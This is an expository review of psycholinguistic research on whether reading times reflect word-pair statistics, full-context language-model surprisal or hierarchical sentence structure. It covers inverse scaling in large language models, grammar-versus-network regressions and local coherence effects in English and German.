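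A regression with both log probabilities combines them in much the same way. It multiplies each by a coefficient, β, and adds the results to predict the reading time. Apart from the rescaling, the two coefficients therefore imply a weight:

γ = β_n-gram ÷ (β_n-gram + β_full)

The bigram coefficients were −1.49 and −2.30, which gives a weight of 0.39. The table compares the weights implied by reading times with those that best predict the text.

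| N-gram model | Best weight for predicting the text | Weight implied by reading times | Perplexity at the best weight | Perplexity at the reading-time weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0.02 | 0.80 | 73 | 484 |
| Bigram | 0.07 | 0.39 | 72 | 90 |
| Trigram | 0.08 | 0.44 | 72 | 89 |

If the bigram model were only correcting the network's errors about English, the weight estimated for it from reading times should have been about 0.07. The estimate was 0.39, and at that weight the mixture predicts the text worse than the network alone. The same is true of the trigram model at 0.44. The effects are therefore larger than correcting the network's errors would produce.

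With the invented probabilities for *The keys to the cabinet*, *are* is 20 times as likely as *is* when the bigram weight is zero. A weight of 0.07 lowers that ratio to about 14, and a weight of 0.39 lowers it to 2.4.

The exact weights are uncertain. Much of the effect of surprisal spills over onto the next word, so a ratio based only on the current word understates its role. For the previous word, the implied weights were 0.16 for bigrams and 0.26 for trigrams, and Goodkind and Bicknell concede that these might be little more than corrections. Adding the coefficients for both words before dividing gives 0.26 for bigrams and 0.33 for trigrams, still about four times the best weights for predicting text.

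A more basic objection is that the network could be a poor guide to what readers expect, even though the calculation shows that it is not merely a poor predictor of newspaper text. Goodkind and Bicknell replied that language models that predict text better had also been found to predict reading times better. They saw no reason why a good model should match readers better after being made worse, unless readers give extra weight to nearby words.

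They suggest two broad explanations for that extra weight. Readers may find frequent word pairs especially easy, for instance because the visual system has learned to recognise them. Or readers may use the whole context but remember it imperfectly, with the most recent words remembered best, as the theory of lossy-context surprisal proposes. If the second explanation is right, local statistics predict reading times even though readers keep no separate record of word pairs.

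### Better language models, worse predictions of reading

For years, studies consistently found that language models with lower perplexity fit reading times more closely (reviewed in Oh and Schuler, 2022, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*). Larger Transformers then reversed this trend. Oh and colleagues compared different sizes of the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models. The larger versions predicted text better but were worse at predicting both self-paced reading times and go-past times, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling (Liu and Mei, 2026, *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*).

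To find out why larger models fit human reading times poorly, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training data. Most models of contemporary size fit best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and worse after that. Oh and Schuler concluded that larger models fit poorly mainly because they are trained on so much data, though a model also needs to be a certain size to capture human expectations.

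Newer work shows the same pattern. Liu and Mei tested how well models from the GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families helped predict self-paced reading times from 181 people and eye movements from the Provo Corpus, which were recorded as people read short passages. The small version of GPT-2 improved the predictions most, ahead of the largest GPT-2 and of Llama models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

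Rare words explain at least part of why stronger language models predict reading times less well. A model trained on hundreds of billions of words can predict an unusual name or technical term that surprises most readers. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, cite work by Oh and Schuler showing that stronger models give relatively low surprisal to infrequent words, particularly nouns and adjectives. Their surprisals therefore underestimate how long people spend on those words. Overconfidence may also contribute. According to Liu and Mei, large models concentrate probability on fewer continuations than readers do, and spreading it more evenly recovers some of the lost fit to reading times.

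Inverse scaling weakens the reply to the basic objection. If a model can predict text too well to resemble a reader, making its predictions worse might bring it closer to readers for reasons unrelated to word pairs. The network Goodkind and Bicknell used may not have reached that point, since it was trained on only 800 million words. But the two-billion figure comes from Transformers and may not apply to their network, which was of a different kind.

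A model also fits reading times better when it makes less use of distant words. Michaelov and Levy cite several ways to do this. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022) shortened the context available to a model, other researchers reduced a model's memory capacity, and Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) added a recency bias, so that words count for less the further back they are.

These changes suggest that recent words affect readers more than they affect an ordinary Transformer. They don't isolate the effect of the last one or two words, because a model with a recency bias can still link *are* to *keys*, though perhaps more weakly. A 2025 study by Oh and Schuler, also cited by Michaelov and Levy, supports a role for local statistics more directly. Adding word frequency and bigram surprisal improved a regression more when its full-context surprisals came from better language models, perhaps because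 the simpler measures made up for something those models had lost.

### The n-gram hypothesis

Michaelov and Levy propose that better models fit reading times worse because they resemble n-gram models less. On this hypothesis, short-range statistics shape reading times in ordinary text, and a language model fits best when its predictions are most like those statistics. Earlier results from Pythia, a family of Transformers, had suggested this. Pythia models come closest to bigram and trigram probabilities at about two billion training tokens, which is also when they fit reading times best.

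In their first experiment, they calculated surprisals without neural networks, using strings of one to five words from six collections of text: OpenWebText, C4, the Pile, Dolma, DCLM and OLMo-Mix, which ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. They then correlated the surprisals with average reading times for 2,449 words in the Provo Corpus. Liu and Mei report 84 eye-tracking participants in that corpus, while Michaelov and Levy report 470, which may be the number who took part in its cloze task.

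Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated most strongly with reading times, usually with little difference between them. The correlations fell with each step from trigrams to five-grams. Larger text collections tended to worsen the fit for these longer strings, a pattern called inverse scaling, while the fit for unigrams and bigrams stayed the same or improved slightly. The source of the text also mattered, since C4, a broad sample of the web, gave a better fit than its size would suggest.

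The next experiment used ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at many points in their training. For each saved copy, Michaelov and Levy calculated how strongly the model's surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals and how strongly they correlated with reading times. They then correlated these two measures across the copies, and the result for first-pass time was 0.993.

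A third experiment added two more families of models, Open GPT-2 and Gemstone, and the Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus (GECO), in which 14 people read a novel. Open GPT-2 is a pair of models trained with several random starting points, and Gemstone is a set of 22 models with up to two billion parameters. The GECO analysis covered 43,251 words. The table gives the results for first-pass time.

| Models | Reading data | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
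|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

Bigrams gave the highest figure in every row. Trigrams did better on some other measures, including first-fixation duration in most comparisons.

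### Is there time to use the whole sentence?

Michaelov and Levy also suggest why readers might rely on short strings. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after people see a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400. Researchers associate the N400 with activating what the brain knows about the word, and later responses with fitting the word into the sentence. But during first-pass reading, people spend less than 250 milliseconds on the average word, and they need some of that time to prepare the next eye movement.

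Suppose a reader looks at *cabinet* for 250 milliseconds, takes 40 to move to *are*, and looks at *are* for another 250. Preparing to leave *are* takes at least 110 milliseconds, so it must begin by about 430 milliseconds after the reader first looked at *cabinet*. Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450. The N400 to *cabinet* is still under way at that point, so the time spent on *are* can hardly depend on a complete interpretation of everything up to *cabinet*, though it could depend on a bigram prediction, which needs only the identity of that word.

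The argument is plausible for the last word, but it does not apply to earlier ones. The reader saw *keys* several words before *are*, early enough to register a plural subject. Even if the reader has not yet fitted *cabinet* into the sentence, the plural subject could affect how long they look at *are*. Michaelov and Levy accept that information from before the last word may play a part. Readers also gain some time because they begin to take in a word before looking directly at it, as Wong and colleagues explain.

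### What the correlations leave open

The figure of 0.993 is the correlation, across copies of a model, between each copy's correlation with bigram surprisal and its correlation with reading time. It does not mean that bigram probability predicts reading times almost perfectly. Suppose three copies have correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with bigram surprisal, and 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36 with reading time. The correlation between these two sets of numbers is exactly 1, yet even the best copy accounts for only 13% of the variation in reading times.

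Training also tends to raise the figure. An almost untrained model's surprisals correlate with neither bigram statistics nor reading times, and both correlations rise as the model learns about words. The later stages of training are more informative because both correlations then fall. In Pythia and Open GPT-2, the fit to first-pass time follows the correlation with bigram statistics much more closely than the correlation with unigram statistics. This supports the hypothesis, although in Gemstone the two are almost indistinguishable.

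A larger problem is that these simple correlations lack the usual controls for word length and frequency. Common words are often short and tend to have high transition probabilities, so a model could fit better by matching bigrams even if readers paid no attention to word pairs. The first experiment adds to this concern because unigram surprisal, which ignores the preceding word, usually did about as well as bigram surprisal. The exception was first-fixation duration, for which bigram surprisal did substantially better. This agrees with McDonald and Shillcock's original experiments, but all the correlations with this measure were low.

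Frequency is known to have a large effect on reading times. According to Michaelov and Levy, Opedal and colleagues found in 2024 that frequency alone could explain much of the apparent effect of surprisal. Frequency does not seem to explain all of that effect. Wong and colleagues report that Shain found surprisal from GPT-2 predicted reading times independently of frequency, using reading times gathered by three methods from six collections of ordinary text. Michaelov and Levy also cite Shain for the finding that frequency often predicts reading times even when the analysis includes surprisal.

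The converse result is hard to reconcile with surprisal theory, under which a word's frequency should matter only through its probability in context. It is also weak evidence for the claim about transition probability, because readers may recognise a common word quickly just from having seen it many times, whatever came before it. In the Goodkind and Bicknell study, the coefficient for the log frequency of the current word was −12.40, about eight times the coefficient for its log bigram probability. The study found bigram and trigram effects after accounting for frequency and length, so it is better evidence about word sequences than the newer correlations are. However, it had only ten readers, and the bigram effect was small.

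Michaelov and Levy accept that people who are reading also use more complex relations between words than n-grams capture, and they cite evidence that more powerful language models predict the N400 better even while they predict reading times worse. Their main conclusion is that, so far as language statistics affect the reading of ordinary text, n-grams capture the effect best. This goes a little further than their results support, because the neural models at their best correlated slightly more closely with reading times than the n-grams did. They suggest that the neural models may be better at estimating the probability of rare sequences, or may have learned which words are related in meaning.

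The size of such effects also varies between texts. Chen and colleagues found that surprisal, whether from their n-gram model or their Transformer, had a larger effect in difficult news passages than in easy ones, even though the two sets had similar average surprisal. An effect size estimated from newspaper editorials may therefore not apply to a novel.

Effects of distant words are also hard to detect in ordinary text. Michaelov and Levy point out that writers generally try to be coherent, whereas experimenters build sentences around known sources of difficulty. Attractors like *cabinet* are also rare in ordinary text, so a reader who relied heavily on word pairs would make few mistakes, and might spend about as long on most words as a reader who followed the structure closely.

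## Does phrase structure predict reading times beyond word sequences?

The Dundee Corpus of newspaper reading contains the sentence *The wonders of broadband are not at issue*. The verb agrees with *wonders*, and *broadband* is an attractor, like *cabinet* in the earlier example. If readers build the phrase *the wonders of broadband* and use it to predict the verb, surprisal from a grammar should help explain how long they look at *are*. Researchers have tested this on whole texts by putting surprisal from grammars and surprisal from word sequences into the same regression.

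### Grammars against networks

Frank and Bod (2011) started the dispute by reporting that grammars predicted reading times less well than sequence models did. They replaced every word with its part of speech, using 45 classes that distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns. Class probabilities are easier to estimate than word probabilities. Classes also carry no word meanings, so an effect of class surprisal should reflect sentence structure alone. They trained the models on 49,208 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with hand-drawn syntax trees.

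Eight of the models were phrase-structure grammars, which learned the probabilities of their rules from the trees. In the simplest, a rule's probability depended only on the phrase being expanded, while the others also took account of phrases higher in the tree. Another seven were Markov models, another name for n-gram models, which predicted each class from the previous one, two or three. The last six were echo state networks, a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it at every word:

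new state = f(W₁ × old state + W₂ × current word class)

Here f is a fixed function, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. A further set, the output weights, turns the state into a probability for each possible next class. Training normally adjusts all the weights, but in an echo state network W₁ and W₂ keep their initial random values and training adjusts only the output weights.

The echo state network was chosen because its weights in W₁ are random. Other researchers had argued that ordinary recurrent networks can learn hierarchical structure by adjusting these weights, which an echo state network can't do. A Markov model can't learn trees either, but it uses only the words inside its window. An echo state network isn't limited to a window, so a good result for it supports prediction from the full context, not just from the last word or two.

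Not everyone accepts that such a network is free of structure. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, group recurrent networks with grammars because both represent the context abstractly. Their main example is a network with trained recurrent weights, so the grouping fits an echo state network less well. But even with random recurrent weights, the network's state keeps some trace of earlier words, and the output weights could learn to use a trace of *wonders*. The comparison therefore tests whether explicit trees help, which is a narrower question than whether readers are sensitive to structure.

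Frank and Bod used reading times from the ten readers of the Dundee Corpus. After excluding skipped words, words at the ends of lines and a few other kinds, they had 191,380 data points. Their baseline regression included each word's length, frequency and position, its probability given the previous word and given the next word, and whether the reader had looked at the neighbouring words.

The best grammars predicted the word classes better than any sequence model, but the networks predicted the reading times better. Frank and Bod then tested whether the best grammar improved a regression that already contained the best network, and vice versa. The table gives the chi-square statistics, including those for two other reading measures from the study's *Supplementary material*. Each statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Right-bounded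 time is all the time spent on a word before the eyes first move past it.

| Reading measure | Grammar added to network | Network added to grammar |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | 0.95 | 7.56 |
| Right-bounded time | 0.71 | 6.14 |
| Go-past time | 0.08 | 3.19 |

Frank and Bod concluded that hierarchical structure does not noticeably affect what readers expect next, though they did not claim that it plays no part in reading. They mention an experiment in which people read faster after *or* when *either* had appeared earlier, an effect that other researchers had explained with a grammar.

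The result is less decisive than it looks, because the two sets of surprisals had a correlation of 0.89 and so neither model could add much to the other's predictions. The network's advantage was also small, since a chi-square of 7.56 is a gain in log-likelihood of less than 4 over more than 190,000 reading times.

### Better counts and grammars with words

In *Sequential vs. Hierarchical Syntactic Models of Human Incremental Sentence Processing*, Fossum and Levy (2012) reanalysed the same data and found a problem in the baseline. Its bigram probabilities were supposed to combine counts from the British National Corpus and the Dundee Corpus, but they appeared to use only the Dundee Corpus, which has 51,501 words, far too few to represent a reader's experience of English.

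In the original baseline, the main coefficient for transition probability has the wrong sign, as if readers spent longer on words that were more likely after the previous word. This fits the diagnosis above, because small counts could produce the wrong sign. If a rare word occurs once in a corpus, a plain count gives the next word a probability of 1, and people tend to read slowly just after a rare word.

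Fossum and Levy first kept the original models and changed only the controls. They added word frequencies and bigram probabilities from the *Wall Street Journal*, the Brown Corpus and the British National Corpus, with better smoothing. The differences between grammars and sequence models then disappeared, including the network's advantage.

Next they trained the grammars on words instead of classes. Such a grammar can split a word's surprisal into a part for its class and a part for the particular word, while a model trained only on classes gives just the first part. Suppose that after *The keys to the cabinet* the probability of a plural verb is 0.25, and that *are* makes up 40% of the plural verbs that occur there. The probability of *are* is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, as in the earlier invented example, and its surprisal of 3.32 bits consists of 2 bits for the class and 1.32 for the word.

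Each word-based grammar significantly improved a regression that already contained the best network, with chi-squares from 6.96 to 23.45. The network also improved regressions that already contained each grammar, but by less, with chi-squares from 4.49 to 7.58. The strongest model was the Berkeley grammar, which divides categories such as "noun phrase" into many finer ones. These figures come from the 148,829 data points left after Fossum and Levy also had to exclude words that were rare in the training text.

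However, the comparison was unequal because the grammars now used words while the network still used only classes. The result shows that information about words helps, but not whether trees do. Fossum and Levy planned to build sequence models with words next. Their results support their claim that the original conclusion was premature, but do not establish the opposite conclusion. The class part of surprisal predicted reading times better than the word part. This is some evidence for structure, although word frequencies and bigrams in the baseline may already have accounted for much of the word part.

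Van Schijndel and Schuler (2015), in *Hierarchic syntax improves reading time prediction*, made the sequence controls much stronger. They replaced bigrams with five-grams estimated from 2.96 billion words of news, and they added a second control to account for skipped words. If a reader's eyes jump from *keys* to *cabinet* in *keys to the cabinet*, the usual control covers only the probability of *cabinet*, although the reader must also have taken in or guessed *to the*. The second control is the sum of the log probabilities of *to*, *the* and *cabinet*. Each control improved the predictions when the other was already present.

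Surprisal from a grammar still improved the fit to reading times, raising the log-likelihood by about 7 for both first-pass and go-past times (chi-squares of about 14). A second grammar was designed to track relations between distant words, and each grammar improved the fit beyond the other. But in the regression for first-pass times, the coefficient for the sequence measure, summed five-gram probabilities, was about three times as large as that for either grammar. Van Schijndel and Schuler concluded that reading times depend mostly on local structure and somewhat on more distant words.

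Brennan and Hale (2019) report a similar result from recordings of electrical brain activity (*Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*).

The 2015 study is good evidence against the claim that the last few words alone explain reading times. It is weaker evidence that phrase structure matters, because a grammar can use the whole sentence so far, while a five-gram model uses only the previous four words. Some of the grammar's contribution may come from this longer context. A neural network given all the preceding words but no phrase structure would have been a better comparison.

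### A theory without trees

Frank, Bod and Christiansen (2012), in *How Hierarchical is Language Use?*, turned the earlier reading result into part of a general theory. They accept that hierarchical structure is useful for describing languages. Their claim is that people rarely, if ever, need it to use one. Where a linguist might analyse a sentence as

[Sentences [ [can [be analysed] ] [as [hierarchically structured] ] ] ]

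they propose that a reader does something closer to

[Sentences] [can be analysed] [as hierarchically structured]

The reader still groups words, but the groups form a sequence and contain no smaller groups. Christiansen describes them as "little clumps" linked to meanings in a press release by Kelley (2012), which compares them to clusters of beads on a string. A familiar phrase like *bread and butter* may be one clump. This claim is about how the mind represents a sentence, so it differs from both statistical claims. A reader who grouped words this way could still use the whole preceding context to predict the next word.

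Frank and colleagues argue first from simplicity. The words of every sentence come in an order, whereas a tree appears only after analysis, so they think the burden of proof is on those who propose trees. Their second argument is that a new mental ability specific to grammar is hard to explain by evolution. They think it more likely that language reused older abilities for learning sequences of events and actions. They compare language to arithmetic. An arithmetic expression also has a hierarchical structure, but that doesn't mean the brain uses such structures to calculate.

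Frank and colleagues also cite experiments on word order in German and Dutch. Both languages can express a sentence like *Johanna helped the men teach Hans to feed the horses* with all the nouns before the verbs. German puts the verbs in the reverse order of their nouns, so the noun–verb pairs nest inside one another, while Dutch puts them in the same order, so the pairs cross. People find the crossed order easier to understand. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the very long link between the first noun and the last verb in the nested order, and they note that recurrent networks reproduce the difference. The difficulty of nesting would also fit a theory in which readers build trees with limited memory.

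The simplicity argument depends on whether rows of clumps can replace trees. In [*The wonders*] [*of broadband*] [*are not at issue*], the verb must agree with the first clump, not the second, and the brackets don't show why. Frank and colleagues sketch a preliminary model in which the mind handles several sequences in parallel and switches between them. In a mailing-list discussion also titled *How hierarchical is language use?*, a participant who signed as Florian objected that this restates hierarchy in other words. The objection has force, because a reader who leaves one phrase, finishes another and returns to the first must remember which phrase is unfinished, and that is much of the information in a tree. The University of Amsterdam's *Language use simpler than presumed* (2012) describes the principle as shown to hold for highly complex sentences, a stronger claim than Frank and colleagues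 make in their abstract.

### Syntactic complexity against transition probability

Surprisal computed from a grammar reflects both structure and probability. Kapteijns and Hintz (2021), in *Comparing predictors of sentence self-paced reading times*, tried to separate the two. They measured structure by counting the grammatical links a reader can complete at each word, such as the link between a verb and an earlier subject. They measured probability with two bigram scores. The forward score is based on the probability of the current word given the previous one, and the backward score is based on the probability of the previous word given the current one. For both, a higher score means a less likely pair.

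Kapteijns and Hintz analysed self-paced reading data from 71 of the 73 Dutch readers they tested. Each read 160 sentences, more than half of which contained a relative clause. With only word length, frequency and position as controls, readers were slower at words that completed more links to earlier dependents (t = 5.40, where values beyond about 2 are significant). This effect was no longer significant when the two bigram measures were added to the regression (t = 0.18), while the backward measure had a large effect (t = 19.34). Kapteijns and Hintz concluded that transition probability had more robust effects than syntactic complexity.

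But the effect of ordinary transition probability went the wrong way (t = −4.90), since people read less likely words faster. Simple algebra suggests a reason. The probability of a pair is the same whichever word one starts from, so

backward surprisal = forward surprisal + surprisal of the previous word alone − surprisal of the current word alone

The regression already included the forward measure and the current word's frequency, so the backward measure added little more than the frequency of the previous word, which was not among the controls. Spillover from rare previous words would produce a strong backward effect. It would also make the forward coefficient negative, because the backward measure includes the forward one and a negative coefficient cancels it out.

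If this explanation is right, the study shows that its measure of structure overlaps with simple properties of words, not that Dutch readers predict each word from the one before. Adding the previous word's frequency to the regression would test the explanation.

### Parsers against neural language models

Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022), in *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators*, built a parser that constructs a tree word by word, tracks who does what to whom, and uses a word's spelling to identify its form, for instance that *said* is the past tense of *say*. They trained it on syntax trees of *Wall Street Journal* sentences and compared its surprisals with those of three other parsers, a five-gram model trained on about 3 billion tokens, two recurrent networks and GPT-2 XL, a Transformer trained on about 8 billion tokens.

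The parser gave the best fit to 385,197 self-paced reading times. It also fit 97,392 go-past times from the Dundee Corpus well, and it fit both datasets significantly better than GPT-2 XL did, despite being trained on little text. The five-gram model also fit the self-paced reading times better than all the neural language models did.

Several details weaken the case for phrase structure. GPT-2 XL was a weak comparison, because the study also found that larger GPT-2 models predicted reading times less well. The baseline for self-paced reading included only word length and position as predictors, not word frequency, although it did allow each word its own average reading time. Oh, Clark and Schuler also added each model to the baseline separately, so they did not test whether the parser improves predictions when a neural model is already in the regression.

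They also removed parts of the parser to see which ones mattered. Removing the component for word forms worsened the fit much more than removing the labels for syntactic categories, which barely changed it. Much of the parser's success may therefore have come from its information about words. When they switched to a regression method that allows a hard word to affect reading times on the following words, the category labels did matter. But with that method, the five-gram model fit self-paced reading best.

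### Do the eyes seek out central words?

Eye-tracking records show where readers look as well as how long they look there. In *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading*, Wang, Wu and Li (2025) studied the order in which 12 people looked at the words of 400 sentences from film reviews. They counted a word as central if it was the main word of the sentence, usually the verb, or had a direct grammatical link to it. They calculated how often the eyes moved from one central word to another.

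Such moves made up 22% of all moves between words, compared with the 17% expected if the eyes had visited every word in order. The difference remained significant when Wang and colleagues excluded regressions. They concluded that readers anticipate the structure and aim for its central words.

A simpler explanation is that readers skip short, common words. In the paper's example, *The girl lived in the house*, the central words are *girl*, *lived* and *house*. Reading every word in order takes five moves, only one of which joins two central words. A reader who skips *the* and *in* makes two moves, and both join central words. A tendency to skip short words could therefore produce this pattern without a tree. The comparison with strict word order does not allow for such skipping, so a better baseline would be a simulated reader that skips words based only on their length and frequency.

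A second analysis measured how far the order in which readers looked at the words differed from the order of the text, by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The depth of the sentence's tree had the largest standardised coefficient (0.40), followed by the familiarity of its words (0.37) and average surprisal from GPT-2 (0.19). The first two are too close to rank with confidence.

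A larger concern is that Wang and colleagues did not include sentence length in their analysis. Someone who skips a quarter of the words will skip two in an eight-word sentence and eight in a 32-word sentence, and longer sentences usually have deeper trees. The analysis did include the number of clauses, but that is a poor substitute for the number of words. The claim that structure "dominates" the reading path is unproven until someone controls for length.

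### Training on scrambled text

In *Structure in Training Data Matters Less Than Expected*, Škrjanec removed structure from the training text of language models. Three small GPT-2 models were each trained on 13 million tokens. The first was trained on normal English. For the second, Škrjanec swapped the words in each successive pair, so that *take it out of* became *it take of out*. For the third, Škrjanec randomly shuffled all the words in each sentence. When tested on normal English, the three models had perplexities of 104, 617 and 3,161, or average surprisals of about 6.7, 9.3 and 11.6 bits.

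Surprisal from the normal model improved the prediction of reading times most on all four collections of reading data. Surprisingly, the third model also improved the predictions on all four. It could learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence but nothing about their order, so it had no information about phrase structure or transition probabilities. Part of the fit between surprisal and reading times evidently requires neither.

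That part may be related to topic, since *anemia* is more likely in a sentence that mentions *cell*, or to word frequency. Škrjanec controlled for frequency, length and position, but a model trained on shuffled sentences could still correct errors in the frequency measure. The baseline had no bigram probabilities, so the experiment can't show how much of the normal model's advantage comes from word pairs and how much from longer patterns.

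The second model beat the third on the Dundee Corpus, on the self-paced reading data and on first-pass times in GECO, but it did not significantly improve the predictions for total reading times in GECO or for either measure in the Provo Corpus. These failures are weak evidence about structure. The swapped text still contains everything needed to recover the phrases, since anyone who knows the rule can swap the pairs back. Škrjanec also tested the model on English after it had learned a language with a different word order.

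### Why the answer keeps changing

Every result so far depends on the baseline used for comparison. Better bigram counts eliminated the network's advantage over the grammars, and bigram measures eliminated the effect of syntactic complexity in Dutch. A strict test of whether structure matters beyond prediction would start with word surprisal, computed from the full context by a model that fits reading times well, and then add a measure of structure. None of these reading-time studies does exactly that. Most compare a grammar with a sequence model that ignores either the words themselves or distant context.

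The answer also depends on whether the models use words or word classes. Clark (2023), in *Exploring Surprisal from Various Language Models for Predicting English Reading Times*, tested nine models on native speakers of English, Chinese, Korean and Spanish reading English. An n-gram model of words, or of words with their classes, did best in every group. But among the models that used only syntactic information, those with trees beat the one without. Taken alone, each result would lead to a different conclusion about whether trees are necessary.

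Word classes isolate structure, but they leave out much of what makes a word predictable. They can also give a model information that a reader has to work out. In the garden-path sentence *The horse raced past the barn fell*, the correct class for *raced* is "past participle", and this label immediately rules out *raced* as the main verb.

Finally, the accounts rarely make different predictions for ordinary text. About 5% of subject–verb pairs in the Wikipedia analysis had an attractor. If one word in ten is a verb that has to agree with a subject, an attractor comes before about one word in 200, or some 260 verbs in the whole Dundee Corpus. In the invented example, the surprisal of *are* was 3.3 bits higher given *cabinet* alone than given the full context, which corresponds to about 13 milliseconds of extra reading time. Averaged over all the words in a text, the difference is less than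 a tenth of a millisecond per word. Experimenters can make it larger by writing sentences with an attractor before every verb.

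## What happens when local word statistics and sentence structure disagree?

*The player tossed a frisbee* is a grammatical English sentence. The same words appear in *The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team*, but they can't form a clause there because *the player* is already the object of *smiled at*. The opposing team tossed the frisbee, and *tossed a frisbee* is short for *who was tossed a frisbee*, a form called a reduced relative clause. Tabor, Galantucci and Richardson (2004), in *Effects of merely local syntactic coherence on sentence processing*, used such sentences to test whether readers build phrases that the earlier words rule out.

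### A clause that can't be a clause

A reader who fits each new word into the sentence so far should never take *the player* as the subject of *tossed*. Slow reading at *tossed* would be weak evidence that readers do this, since reduced relative clauses are hard to read anyway. Tabor and colleagues therefore tested *thrown* as well, which can't be a past-tense verb, so *the player thrown a frisbee* can't stand as a clause of its own. They presented both verbs with and without *who was*. If the missing *who was* is the only difficulty, leaving it out should slow readers equally with either verb.

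The table gives the average self-paced reading times in milliseconds for the 40 readers in the analysis.

| Version | *tossed* or *thrown* | Next word (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| *the player tossed* | 542 | 632 |
| *the player who was tossed* | 397 | 451 |
| *the player thrown* | 475 | 520 |
| *the player who was thrown* | 468 | 471 |

Omitting the words *who was* slowed reading by 145 milliseconds at *tossed* and by 7 at *thrown*. The extra slowdown with *tossed* compared with *thrown* is called the local coherence effect. After adjustments for word length and extreme values, it was 73 milliseconds at the verb and averaged 50 milliseconds per word over the verb and the next three words.

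Readers took longer to read *tossed* than *thrown* right after *player*, although *tossed* is presumably the more likely next word, because players toss things. Transition probability doesn't seem to explain this, since readers should have read *tossed* faster if they simply found likely word pairs easier. They seem to have trouble because they analyse the nearby words as a clause, which is a kind of structure, though the wrong one.

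Edward Gibson proposed an explanation based on the word *tossed* alone. It is much more often a past-tense verb than a participle, and this bias might briefly override a weak expectation from the context. The second experiment by Tabor and colleagues controls for this bias by keeping the verb the same and changing the noun before it. Readers saw *The bandit worried about the prisoner transported the whole way by the guards*, or the same sentence with *gold* in place of *prisoner*. A prisoner can transport things and gold can't, so only *the prisoner transported* makes sense as the start of a clause. Leaving out *who was* or *that was* added 106 milliseconds to the reading time at the verb after *prisoner* and 27 after *gold*. The verb's bias toward the past tense can't explain that difference.

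Some readers may even have believed the local clause. Readers answered yes to "Did the prisoner transport something?" 27% of the time after a shortened version of the *prisoner* sentence, compared with 18% when the sentence included *who was*. That difference was not significant by itself, but after the shortened version readers were also less likely to agree that someone had transported the prisoner, and the pattern across both questions was significant.

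Tabor and colleagues leave open whether the local clause causes the difficulty or results from it. When they asked another group whether the sentences were grammatical, the group accepted the *tossed* version only 22% of the time, the *thrown* version 39%, and the versions with *who was* 72%. Many readers evidently never found the right structure for the *tossed* sentence. They may have built *the player tossed a frisbee* only after failing to make sense of the whole sentence, to get some meaning from it.

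They also discuss sentences in which readers follow the structure of the whole sentence rather than the local clause. In *The troops who found the enemy spy had shot himself*, the words from *the enemy spy* onwards form a grammatical clause on their own, yet readers preferred *themselves*, which refers to the troops. But here readers had been expecting a verb for *the troops* since the start of the sentence, while nothing in the *coach* sentence leads them to expect *tossed*.

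### Evidence from German

German articles show grammatical case, so a researcher can create a local clause without any ambiguous words. Konieczny (2005), in *The Psychological Reality of Local Coherences in Sentence Processing*, inserted an extra noun phrase after a relative clause:

*Der Abgeordnete, der den Journalisten beschimpft der Politiker, liefert die Beweise.*

The sentence is about a congressman who attacks a journalist, and the extra phrase *der Politiker* ("the politician") makes it ungrammatical. But the words *den Journalisten beschimpft der Politiker* form a normal German sentence on their own, meaning "the politician attacks the journalist". In the control version, the extra phrase was *den Politiker*, which is in the accusative case and so doesn't fit the neighboring words either. Fifty-four students pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error. They caught over 93%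 of the errors in both versions, but they took 149 milliseconds longer when the extra phrase completed a local clause. Gibson's explanation doesn't cover this result, because it applies only when a word has two readings.

The delay disappeared when the relative clause meant "whom the journalist attacks". Konieczny suggests that such clauses may take up so much memory that none is left for a local analysis. The other suggestion is that shorter strings also have an effect. In German, a subject often comes right after the verb, as in questions, so the verb alone favours *der*. When the clause means "who attacks the journalist", the longer string *den Journalisten beschimpft* favours *der* too. When it means "whom the journalist attacks", the longer string favours *den*, and the two preferences may cancel out. If so, this result is closer to an effect of word-string statistics than the *tossed*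 result is. The German result also differs from the English one because a likely string made an error harder to notice, rather than making a correct sentence harder to read.

Listeners also seem to interpret local clauses. Konieczny, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Local syntactic coherence interpretation*, played sentences about an astronaut who discovers an alien while 24 people looked at three pictures. In one version the astronaut discovered it *überrascht*, which can mean "in surprise" or "surprises". The string *die Astronautin überrascht den Außerirdischen* can therefore mean "the astronaut surprises the alien", which one picture showed. From about 0.1 to 1.7 seconds after the end of *überrascht*, people looked at this picture more than they did after an unambiguous adverb. When the word *gerade* ("just") separated *überrascht* from the astronaut, the extra looks began only after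 about 1.5 seconds, so the ambiguous word alone does not explain the effect well. However, the critical strings came from recordings of main clauses, whose intonation may have encouraged the local reading.

These effects also occur outside specially written sentences. Bicknell, Demberg and Levy (2008), in *Local Coherences in the Wild*, reported them in the newspaper texts of the Dundee Corpus.

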